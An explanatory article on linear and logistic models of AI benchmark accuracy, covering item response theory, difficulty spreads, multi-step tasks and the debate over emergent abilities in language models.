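# Linear and logistic models of benchmark accuracy, and what they show about AI progress

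## Accuracy, ability and the two models

Linear and logistic models of benchmark accuracy are simple ways to relate an AI system's test score to another quantity, such as its release date, the computing power used to train it, or an estimate of its ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to score AI systems. Accuracy is the percentage of items a system answers correctly. Developers publish accuracies with most new AI systems, and many claims about the speed of AI progress are based on them.

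Most readers use a benchmark score to judge how good a system is at mathematics or programming, and how fast such systems are improving. Statisticians call this underlying skill latent ability. Nobody observes it directly, so they use a model to infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Converting accuracy to ability requires a rule, and the choice of rule matters. If one class moves from 50% to 60% on an arithmetic test and another moves from 90% to 96%, both have learned something, but which learned more depends on how hard the last few questions are, which the percentages don't show.

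### The two equations

Write p for accuracy and x for whatever is supposed to predict it. The linear model is

p = a + bx

so that each extra unit of x adds b to accuracy, wherever the system starts. The logistic model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer, so a system that gets 80% of items right has odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, or logit. In this model each extra unit of x adds b to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)), an S-shaped curve that approaches 0% on one side and 100% on the other without reaching either. Its slope is b·p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. The slope is about a third of that maximum at 90% and 4% of it at 99%.

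The two models can disagree about which of two gains is larger.

| Change in accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Odds before and after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 96% | 6 | 9 and 24 | 0.98 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.010 and 0.020 | 0.70 |

The class that started at 50% improved more under the linear model, but under the logistic model the other class improved more than twice as much. The bottom row shows a drawback of the logistic model. Going from 1% to 2% on a benchmark of 100 items takes one more correct answer, which a system might get by luck. The standard error of the log-odds on such a benchmark is about 0.2 for a system at 50% and about 0.7 for a system at 2%, so plotting log-odds magnifies the noise near 0% and 100% along with the signal.

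Log-odds are also hard to interpret. In *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models*, von Hippel (2015) gives the example of a person with a 40% probability of voting. If a campaign doubles the odds, the probability rises to 57%, but most people guess higher. He prefers a linear model wherever it fits well enough, which it usually does between 20% and 80%, because log-odds are almost a linear function of probability over that range. A line through the logistic curve's 20% and 80% points differs from the curve by less than two percentage points between them. Outside that range, the fit quickly worsens. The same line reaches 100% where the logistic curve is still at 91%, and then predicts accuracies above 100%.

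The linear model can also work over a narrow range near the floor. In *When Can You Fit a Linear Probability Model?* (2017), von Hippel notes that the two models fit about equally well when childhood obesity rates rise from 9% to 13%. But his linear model produced probabilities above 1 for upsets in horse races, where the chance of an upset depends strongly on the number of starters and covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. *In Defense of Logit*, a reply from Statistical Horizons, accepts these points but still favors the logistic model for the vast majority of applications.

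AI benchmarks look more like the horse race, because scores soon leave the middle of the range and may not start there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, and two models that both score 0% can still differ in ability. GPT-2 was a much more capable language model than its predecessor GPT, yet both would get 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

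### Where the S comes from, and what x can be

The logistic curve keeps predictions within bounds, but there is also another reason to use it. Suppose a system answers an item correctly whenever its ability, plus some random variation, exceeds the item's difficulty. A small gain in ability then changes many results when ability is close to the difficulty, but almost none when it is far below or far above. Long's textbook chapter *Binary Outcomes* derives the S-shaped curve from a model of this kind, which is linear in the latent variable (here, ability). The curve that turns ability minus difficulty into a probability of success is called the link function. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the link is the probit curve, which is nearly indistinguishable from the logistic except far into the tails.

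Ho and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, use a link of this kind for whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the discrimination, which sets how steeply the score rises with ability. Item response models, which psychologists built for human exams, estimate abilities and difficulties together in much the same way. Ho and colleagues derive the S-curve from a linear relationship. They assume that accuracy rises roughly linearly with ability unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and that the transitions between these ranges are smooth. They also point out that real tests have narrower limits than 0% and 100%. Random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, which sets a floor, and items with wrong answer keys can lower the ceiling below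 100%, even for an excellent system.

In that formula, x is fitted ability, which the model estimates from the scores themselves. Other analysts use something observable as x. If x is release date, b is the rate of progress per year. If x is training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, it is usually expressed as a logarithm, and b is the gain for each tenfold or twofold increase. If x is loss, a language model's average error in predicting text, b is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. The research organisation METR uses task length, measured as the time a skilled human needs, and b is again negative because systems fail more often at longer tasks.

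Accuracy that follows a straight line against one of these variables may curve against another. If accuracy gains five points with every tenfold increase in compute, the results form a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but against raw compute they rise steeply and then flatten over a long range. Readers therefore need to know what x is, and whether it is on a log scale, to interpret the claim that "the linear model fits".

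### Steady tasks and breakthrough tasks

People usually call a task non-linear when accuracy stays near the floor over a long range of model sizes and then climbs, or climbs early and levels off. Three-digit addition is a well-known example of the late climb. According to Nautilus, smaller versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA, another language model, failed at such sums, and GPT-3 improved when it reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a common measure of its size).

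The example comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2022. They distinguished tasks on which performance rises reliably with model size from "breakthrough" tasks, on which it stays low up to some critical size, and they proposed a numerical measure for each pattern. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, both restate the formulas. Line up the models from smallest to largest and take the gain in score from each model to the next. Then

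linearity = I / √(mean of the squared gains)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared gains)

where I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. One huge gain among many tiny ones inflates the mean and leaves the median almost untouched. It therefore lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness. Some made-up scores show the effect:

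| Pattern | Accuracy of six models, smallest to largest (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Late jump | 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 60 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Early jump, then levelling off | 10, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Exact logistic curve | 0.2, 1.8, 12, 50, 88, 98 | 3.9 | 9.7 |

Neither formula depends on the order of the gains, so a task that jumps at the last step gets the same two numbers as a task that jumps at the first step and then stalls. The bottom row, which is a straight line in log-odds, scores lower on linearity and higher on breakthroughness than the steady rise. BIG-bench uses "linear" to mean linear in the score, so a task that isn't linear in this sense can still follow the logistic model exactly.

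Xia and colleagues picked out 12 steady tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks for their study of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They judged the two measures insufficient on their own, so they also inspected the curves by eye. For *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand instead of using the formulas. They labelled some tasks "emergent" (their word for breakthroughs), some smoothly increasing, and some flat, meaning that every model did about as well as chance. Another 40 tasks fitted no category, some because they had too few examples to show a trend.

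The label may also not be a property of the task. On the breakthrough tasks of Xia and colleagues, scores jump when finished models are compared by size, but the same models' scores rise gradually during training. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on a counting task, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. One seed gave a sharp breakthrough across model sizes and another gave a nearly straight line.

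The scoring rule can also change the shape of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from non-linear metrics, such as giving credit only when every character of an answer is right. Their claim is about how researchers score the task, and it doesn't settle whether the underlying skill grows smoothly.

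### A logistic link and logistic growth

The logistic curve has a second use, older than the first, and confusing the two leads to bad inferences about AI. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) traces both. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the curve in 1838 to describe populations that grow quickly at first and then run out of room. In his equation, the growth rate is proportional both to the current population and to the room that remains, so the population follows an S-shaped curve over time. About a century later, Joseph Berkson used the curve in bio-assay, the testing of drugs and poisons on living things, to give the probability that an organism dies at a given dose. He coined the word "logit" in 1944. The published version of Cramer's history, *The early origins of the logit model* (2004), calls Berkson's use "an altogether different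 role". The ceiling in Verhulst's curve is the largest population there is room for, while Berkson's curve has a ceiling only because no probability can exceed 1.

A benchmark's 100% is the kind of ceiling Berkson described. Suppose AI ability rises by one unit every year and researchers test it on two benchmarks. Both have a logistic link and a discrimination of 1, but the first has a difficulty of 5 and the second a difficulty of 10.

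| Year | Ability | Accuracy, easier benchmark | Accuracy, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 6 | 73% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 8 | 95% | 12% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 12 | 12 | 99.9% | 88% |

Accuracy follows an S-curve in both columns, even though ability never slows. An observer with only the easier benchmark would see rapid progress around year 5 and a stall after year 8, and might conclude that AI had hit a limit. If ability itself grew logistically and levelled off at 6, accuracy on the easier benchmark would level off at 73%, well below its ceiling, and accuracy on the harder one would never pass 2%. A plateau far below a test's ceiling is therefore real evidence of a slowdown, provided the test's items are sound. A plateau close to the ceiling is almost no evidence about AI progress, and a harder test is needed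 to tell whether ability is still growing.

Published work contains both kinds of claim. Ho and colleagues fit a logistic link to 179 models and 38 benchmarks without using any dates, and the estimated abilities rise roughly linearly over time even as benchmarks saturate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes a claim about growth. It compares an S-shaped curve over release dates with METR's exponential trend, places the bend for base models (those without the later training in step-by-step reasoning) just after September 2024, and projects a plateau in the near future. The paper calls its curve a "sigmoid link", which invites confusion between the two kinds of claim because the curve's horizontal axis is release date, not ability.

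The growth claim is much harder to establish, because its ceiling has to be estimated from the data. Verhulst's curve closely matched the population records he had, but when he fitted it to Belgian counts from 1815, 1830 and 1845, it gave a limit of 6.6 million people. Belgium had 10.2 million when Cramer wrote. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920. Their fit matched the American census well from 1790 to 1910 but gave a limit of 197 million, and the population had reached about 270 million by Cramer's time.

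A logistic link avoids that problem because the top of the scale is known in advance, or nearly so. Whether it is better than a straight line still depends on whether the curve fits the accuracies AI systems have produced, including those near the floor and the ceiling, and whether a curve that fits the early scores also predicts the later ones, which Verhulst's did not. If it does both, there is still the question of whether one unit of log-odds or of fitted ability represents the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

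## How item difficulty and task structure shape the curve

A benchmark score is an average over items, so the curve that connects score to ability depends on the items. Two benchmarks can test the same skill on the same systems and still give curves of different shapes, for example because one has a wider range of item difficulty, or because it requires twenty correct steps in a row where the other requires single facts. Decades before anyone tested a language model, psychologists had worked out most of the theory for school and aptitude tests.

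### Curves for single items

The simplest item response model gives each test taker an ability C and each item a difficulty D on the same scale:

P = σ(C − D)

Here P is the probability of a correct answer and σ is the logistic curve. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item. This is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Because every item has the same slope, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability that the test provides, regardless of which items a system got right. This is the best theoretical case for using plain accuracy.

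The two-parameter model adds a discrimination α for each item, which gives the formula that Ho and colleagues fit to whole benchmarks:

P = σ(α(C − D))

Two systems with equal accuracy can now have different estimated abilities, because success on an item with a high α counts for more. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) apply item response models to language models and credit the model with α to Frederic Lord (1952) and Birnbaum (1968). Lord used the normal curve. Later authors often preferred the logistic curve for mathematical convenience, according to *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), a study of a physics test.

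Birnbaum also dealt with guessing. His three-parameter model has a floor g:

P = g + (1 − g)·σ(α(C − D))

Pashley (1991), in *An Alternative Three-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model*, points out that the three-parameter curve is a linear transformation of the two-parameter curve, compressed to fit between the guessing floor, g, and 1. The handbook chapter *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* calls it naive to expect a floor of exactly 25% on four-option items. Weak test takers can score below 25% when a wrong option is tempting, and someone who can rule out two options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

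An upper limit u makes a fourth parameter:

P = g + (u − g)·σ(α(C − D))

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced an upper limit below 100% on the chance of a correct answer and tested it on four data sets. It improved the likelihood in only two of them and hardly changed the students' ability estimates. In human testing, the limit usually represents careless slips by able people. On AI benchmarks it can also represent wrong answer keys, but only roughly, because the true curve for a item with a wrong key can fall as ability rises. On a four-option item of this kind, a guesser scores 25% and an expert scores 0%.

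Floors and ceilings matter most when someone converts scores to log-odds. Solving the last formula for ability gives

ln((P − g) / (u − P)) = α(C − D)

which is the ordinary log-odds only when g is 0 and u is 1. If a system rises from 30% to 35% on a four-option test with sound items, its ordinary log-odds rise by 0.23 and its corrected log-odds by 0.77. If 5% of the items are faulty, a rise from 90% to 93% is worth 0.39 before correction and 0.96 after it. Ignoring the limits therefore understates gains at both ends. But the correction is only as good as the estimates of g and u. With a ceiling of 94% instead of 95%, that last gain becomes 1.43, and few benchmark authors know their error rate to within one point.

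### Averaging the items

If a benchmark has N items, then

accuracy = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

where each P is the height of that item's curve at the system's ability. Truong and colleagues use this sum to turn estimated abilities back into benchmark scores. The idea is much older. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, showed that the relation between score and ability depends on the difficulties of the items and the correlations between them, and he called it "not a simple one".

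Accuracy is roughly the share of items whose difficulty is below the system's ability, because an item far below that ability adds almost a full point to the sum and an item far above it adds almost nothing. The cutoff is gradual. With α = 1, the chance of success on an item rises from 12% to 88% over four units of ability. The benchmark's curve is steeper at ability levels that match the difficulty of more items.

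#### Difficulties that follow a normal distribution

Suppose every item has α = 1 and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation s. The average has no exact formula, but a good approximation takes three steps.

1. Replace the logistic curve by a normal one. At its midpoint σ(x) has a slope of 1/4, and the cumulative normal curve Φ(kx) has a slope of k/√(2π). The slopes match when k = √(π/8), or about 0.63.
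2. Average over the items. The average of Φ(k(C − D)) is exactly Φ(k(C − M)/√(1 + k²s²)), because adding one normal variable to another independent one gives a third.
3. Turn Φ back into σ.

The result is

accuracy ≈ σ((C − M) / √(1 + πs²/8))

So the benchmark follows nearly the same S-curve as its items, but a flatter one.

| Spread of difficulties, s | Slope relative to a single item | Ability needed to go from 20% to 80% |
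|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 9.1 |

This is the best justification for fitting a logistic link to whole benchmarks, as Epoch's capability index does. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope in their formula as a measure of the spread in item difficulty. But a curve can also be flat because the items are equally difficult and all discriminate poorly. Separating the two explanations requires results for individual items rather than benchmark averages.

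The approximation is good in the middle and poorer in the tails. With s = 3 and a system six units above the mean difficulty, the formula gives 94.4% and the exact average is 95.7%, which is about as far apart as the two curves get. At nine units above the mean, the values are 98.6% and 99.4%, a gap of less than one point, but the formula predicts more than twice as many errors as the system would make. In log-odds, the exact curve rises by 1.4 over the first three units above the mean, 1.7 over the next three and 2.1 over the three after that. A log-odds plot of this benchmark would therefore show mild acceleration near the ceiling even if ability grew at a constant rate.

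#### Difficulties spread evenly

Now suppose the difficulties lie evenly between a lowest value L and a highest value H. The average is then exact:

accuracy = [ln(1 + e^(C − L)) − ln(1 + e^(C − H))] / (H − L)

When C is well inside the range, the left-hand logarithm is almost C − L and the right-hand one is almost zero, so accuracy is approximately (C − L)/(H − L), which is linear in C. With difficulties from −10 to 10, each unit of ability adds about five percentage points between about 10% and 90% accuracy.

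| Ability | Accuracy | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | |
| 2 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 89% | 2.13 | 0.75 |

On this benchmark the linear model is right and the logistic model is misleading. An analyst who converted the scores to log-odds would conclude that progress had almost doubled in speed, when the scores had only moved closer to the top. The logistic curve describes each item perfectly in this example, so a curve that fits every item may still not fit the benchmark as a whole.

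#### A gap in the middle

A benchmark can also have many easy items, many nearly impossible ones and little in between. Take 60 items of difficulty 0 and 40 items of difficulty 12:

| Ability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 53% | 59% | 60% | 61% | 65% | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy stays within two points of 60% while ability doubles from 4 to 8. Neither a straight line nor a single logistic curve fits this pattern. A logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling fits the scores up to ability 6 almost perfectly, but it puts the ceiling at 60%, so an analyst could easily conclude that 40% of the items were faulty or that AI had stalled.

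A plateau far below the ceiling is evidence of a slowdown only if the items also cover the range of difficulty that systems are passing through at the time. Benchmark developers can check this by looking at results on individual items, or by giving the test to people of widely different skill.

Average accuracy can stay flat while accuracy rises on some items and falls on others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the score as a weighted sum of an easy part and a hard part, and notes that the total can look stagnant and then rise suddenly if the easy part saturates or gets worse while the hard part improves. For example, if half the items are easy and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 70% while accuracy on the hard half climbs from 0% to 20%, the total stays at 45%. No item model with positive discrimination allows accuracy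 on the easy items to fall as ability increases, because these models assume that more ability means more correct answers.

### Where a straight line is enough

If a benchmark follows a logistic curve, measuring the rate of progress near 50% and assuming it will continue amounts to forecasting along the tangent at the curve's midpoint. The tangent is 0.5 + x/4, where x is the log-odds. When the curve reaches 70%, the tangent is at 71.2%. When the curve reaches 80%, the tangent is at 84.7%, and by symmetry it is at 15.3% when the curve is at 20%. The forecast is therefore off by less than five points between 20% and 80%. When the curve reaches 90%, the tangent has passed 100% and is 15 points too high.

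An error of five points is small compared with the noise on many benchmarks. If a system's true accuracy is 80%, its score on a 100-item benchmark has a standard error of four points, so one score isn't enough to tell whether a line or an S-curve fits better. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the difference starts to become detectable.

The range of accuracy where a straight line safely approximates the curve doesn't depend on the spread of item difficulties. A wider spread stretches the curve sideways, so going from 20% to 80% takes a larger gain in ability, but the gap between the curve and its tangent at any given accuracy stays the same. Floors and ceilings shift the safe range, which runs from 20% to 80% of the distance between them. On a four-option test with sound items, the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 100%, so the safe range is 40% to 85%.

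A linear model is even more natural when items give partial credit. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) calls it a very common choice for items with continuous scores, such as the fraction of a task completed. The paper adds that a logistic curve may be more appropriate if those scores have upper and lower bounds, as nearly all benchmark scores do.

### Tasks in which every step must succeed

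So far each item has had a symmetric curve, which leaves 0% in the same way as it approaches 100%. Long division, a multi-part proof and a programming task that has to pass every test are different, because one mistake spoils the whole answer. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

accuracy = pⁿ

Small improvements in p have large effects when n is large. With n = 20:

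| Success per step, p | Accuracy, p²⁰ | Log-odds of p | Log-odds of accuracy | ln p | ln accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 1.39 | −4.45 | −0.223 | −4.46 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2.20 | −1.98 | −0.105 | −2.11 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 2.94 | −0.58 | −0.051 | −1.03 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 4.60 | 1.50 | −0.010 | −0.20 |

When accuracy on each step rises 19 points, from 0.80 to 0.99, accuracy on the whole task rises 81 points. Exact-match scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blame for many apparent jumps, has the same structure, with each character counting as one step.

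The log-odds columns show that a logistic link is only approximate. If it were exact, each unit of log-odds in p would add the same amount to the log-odds of accuracy. Instead, the log-odds of accuracy rise by 1.87 per unit as p goes from 0.90 to 0.95, but by only 1.26 per unit from 0.95 to 0.99. A straight line in log-odds through the 12% and 36% results would predict 92% accuracy at p = 0.99, ten points too high. The slope at any point is n(1 − p)/(1 − pⁿ), which is close to n when p is small and falls to 1 as p approaches 1. The logistic link is therefore worst when the data come from low scores and the forecast is about high ones.

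The last two columns have no such bend. Since ln(pⁿ) = n·ln p, each figure for the task is exactly 20 times the figure for the step. For tasks of this kind, log accuracy is the scale on which short-task results convert directly to long-task results.

If p itself follows a logistic curve in ability, then accuracy is a logistic curve raised to the power n. Accuracy stays near zero for longer, then rises steeply, and approaches 100% slowly. The curve is steepest at an accuracy of (n/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is 38% for n = 20. For large n, it is close to exp(−e^−(C − D − ln n)), where D is now the difficulty of one step. Adding steps therefore has almost exactly the same effect as raising the difficulty by the increase in ln n. Going from 20 to 40 steps moves the curve right by 0.69 units and barely changes its shape. This gives some support for measuring task length on a log scale, as METR does for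 its success curves.

#### Evidence from a real test

Psychometricians have studied this problem since the 1980s. Lord (1984), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Item Response Functions*, considered an item that people know only if they know two other items, and looked for curves that keep the same form when combined this way. Ordinary logistic curves don't qualify, because the product of two of them isn't logistic. In 2000, Fumiko Samejima proposed raising a logistic curve to a power, using any positive exponent. According to *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021), the exponent represents the number of "cognitive steps" in the item, and an exponent of 1 gives the two-parameter model.

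In *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018) analysed an information technology certification exam taken by 648 people. A computer showed the answer options one at a time in random order, and to get credit, a person had to reject every wrong option that came up and accept the right one. The same item could therefore require one correct decision from one person and four from another, which made the exam close to a natural experiment. The right-hand column below is calculated from the 64% in the top row, assuming that all the decisions are independent and equally hard.

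| Decisions required | Share correct | Average fitted exponent | Prediction from 0.64ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.62 | 64% |
| 2 | 49% | 1.00 | 41% |
| 3 | 37% | 1.49 | 26% |
| 4 | 31% | 1.82 | 17% |

The exponents rise with the number of decisions, as the theory predicts. After a penalty for extra parameters, a model that changed only the exponent fitted better than a two-parameter model with a separate slope and difficulty for every number of options. But the rise isn't proportional, since the exponent for four decisions was only about three times the exponent for one. When Bolt and colleagues forced it to be proportional, the fit got worse, although it was still better than that of any two-parameter model they tried. One possible reason is that accepting a right option is harder or easier than rejecting a wrong one. Another is that people have expectations about when the right option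 will appear. The data therefore support an asymmetric curve, but only roughly support the formula pⁿ.

#### An artificial slowdown

When testing organisations put several school years on one scale, pupils' annual gains often seem to shrink in the higher grades, above all in mathematics. Bolt and Liao (2022), in *Item Complexity*, argue that a likely cause is using symmetric curves for items with many steps. They add that analysts easily miss the asymmetry because the ability scale is so flexible. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) similarly warns that a mismatch between the assumed curve and the true one may distort the ability estimates while the fit still looks fine.

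The same could happen with AI systems if newer benchmarks require longer chains of steps than older ones. A symmetric logistic link would then make steady progress look slower at the top. A wide spread of item difficulties has the opposite effect, as the two examples above showed, so we can't tell the direction of the error without looking at the items.

### Linked steps and repaired errors

The formula pⁿ assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. Without independence, the same average success rate per step can produce very different accuracies on the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, accuracy is 36%. If all the failures fall on the same 5% of tasks, accuracy is 95%. If the failures are spread so that every task contains exactly one, accuracy is 0%.

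Failures tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If p is 0.90 on half the tasks and 1.00 on the rest, the average is still 0.95, but accuracy is 56% instead of 36%. Differences between people and between items have the same effect in the certification exam, which is one reason the actual results are higher than the right-hand column of the table.

More generally, accuracy is always the product of the success rates at each step, which need not be equal, where each rate counts only the attempts that have got every earlier step right. Log accuracy is the sum of the logarithms of those rates. If later steps are harder because the system has to keep track of more material, accuracy will fall faster with length than pⁿ predicts. Steps may also require different skills, so that strength in algebra can't make up for weakness in reading a diagram. Psychometricians have models with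 several abilities for this case, but *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* leaves open how to infer from the responses which kind of model is appropriate.

Repairing errors changes accuracy more than anything else. With p = 0.90 and n = 20, accuracy without repair is 12%. If a system notices every failed step and gets one more try, a step fails only when both tries fail, so p rises to 0.99 and accuracy to 82%. If it notices half its failures, p rises to 0.945 and accuracy to 32%. The power formula still holds in both cases if p is the success rate after repair. Someone who measured p on isolated steps, where the system couldn't check its work, would badly underestimate its accuracy on the full task.

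When a model can retry a whole task, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is the chance of success in one attempt. Five attempts at a task with a 36% success rate per attempt give an 89% chance of success, provided that something, such as automatic tests, can pick out the successful attempt. Truong and colleagues substitute the two-parameter curve for P and average over items to predict benchmark results for any k.

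Averaging over questions also changes the curve. On a single question, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts, k, grows. But across whole benchmarks, researchers found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of k, which is much slower. Truong and colleagues cite the explanation that such benchmarks contain a long tail of extremely difficult questions. Easy questions are solved within a few attempts, so the remaining failures come from questions on which extra attempts help least.

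## Experiments on sudden jumps in accuracy

The formula pⁿ shows that accuracy on a task with many steps can jump while each step improves smoothly. Since 2022, several teams have run experiments to test whether the jumps researchers have reported in language models came about this way. Some kept a model's answers and changed only the scoring rule. Others trained dozens or hundreds of models under controlled conditions.

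### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper gave eight examples from five model families and measured training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3 began to succeed at three-digit addition and similar sums at about 2×10²² FLOP, and LaMDA at about 10²³. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less scored about as well as random guessing, while models trained with 3×10²³ to 5×10²³ scored much higher.

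"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" claimed that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict the abilities that appear only in larger ones. Its best example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without that change.

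Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring rule might be causing the jumps. On six BIG-bench tasks, they measured the models' loss on the correct answer and found that it fell with size even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But this decrease didn't show at what size the scores would jump. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers also couldn't explain the jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

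Showing that a scoring rule can produce a jump in accuracy while the model improves smoothly does not show that it produced the jump on a particular task. Even if it did, someone who had seen only the smaller models might not have been able to predict the jump, because a curve can look smooth afterwards and still have been impossible to extrapolate.

### The same answers under a different score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, starts from a simple model. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

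loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss). With independent errors, pⁿ then gives, for an answer of L tokens,

accuracy = e^(−L·(N/c)^α)

In the made-up numbers below, the answer has five tokens and loss falls to a quarter of its value each time N increases tenfold.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number wrong | Log-odds of all five right |
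|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 3.2 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 | −16.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 | −4.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.0125 | 99% | 94% | 0.1 | 2.7 |

Accuracy on the whole answer is near zero for the two smallest models and then climbs steeply, although loss falls at a constant rate. Neither a linear nor a logistic model in log N fits this curve, because the accuracy gains are uneven and the gains in log-odds shrink from 12 to 1.5. Plotting ln(−ln(accuracy)) against log N does give a straight line, since it falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in N. The average number of wrong tokens changes more gradually than accuracy, but it also levels off, so it isn't linear in log N either.

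Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo add two reasons why a curve can look sharper than it is. A small test can't measure a very low accuracy. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. And if researchers have tested only a few large models, they may have no points on the steep part of the curve.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested its argument on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each answer was scored by exact match and by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, while edit distance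 improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

Because only the scoring method changed, this is good evidence that exact matching produced the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the underlying curve, because many different curves would pass through four points and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one. The experiment also did not test whether the three smaller models' results could predict the largest model's accuracy. Partial credit also measures something different from accuracy, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The jump in exact matches is what matters to someone who needs the right total.

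### Where jumps appear, and how to make one

Most models with reported jumps were private at the time, so Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used published BIG-bench results. They computed the breakthroughness measure for every combination of task, metric and model family. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible jumps. In a list that Wei had labelled by hand, jumps appeared under only 4 metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise.

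That concentration is what one would expect if scoring rules cause jumps, but a metric that many tasks use will account for many jumps whatever the cause. The 92% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. The same paper also raises the possibility of luck. It counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, so some combinations would probably look like jumps by chance. (The paper puts the total at about a million combinations, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

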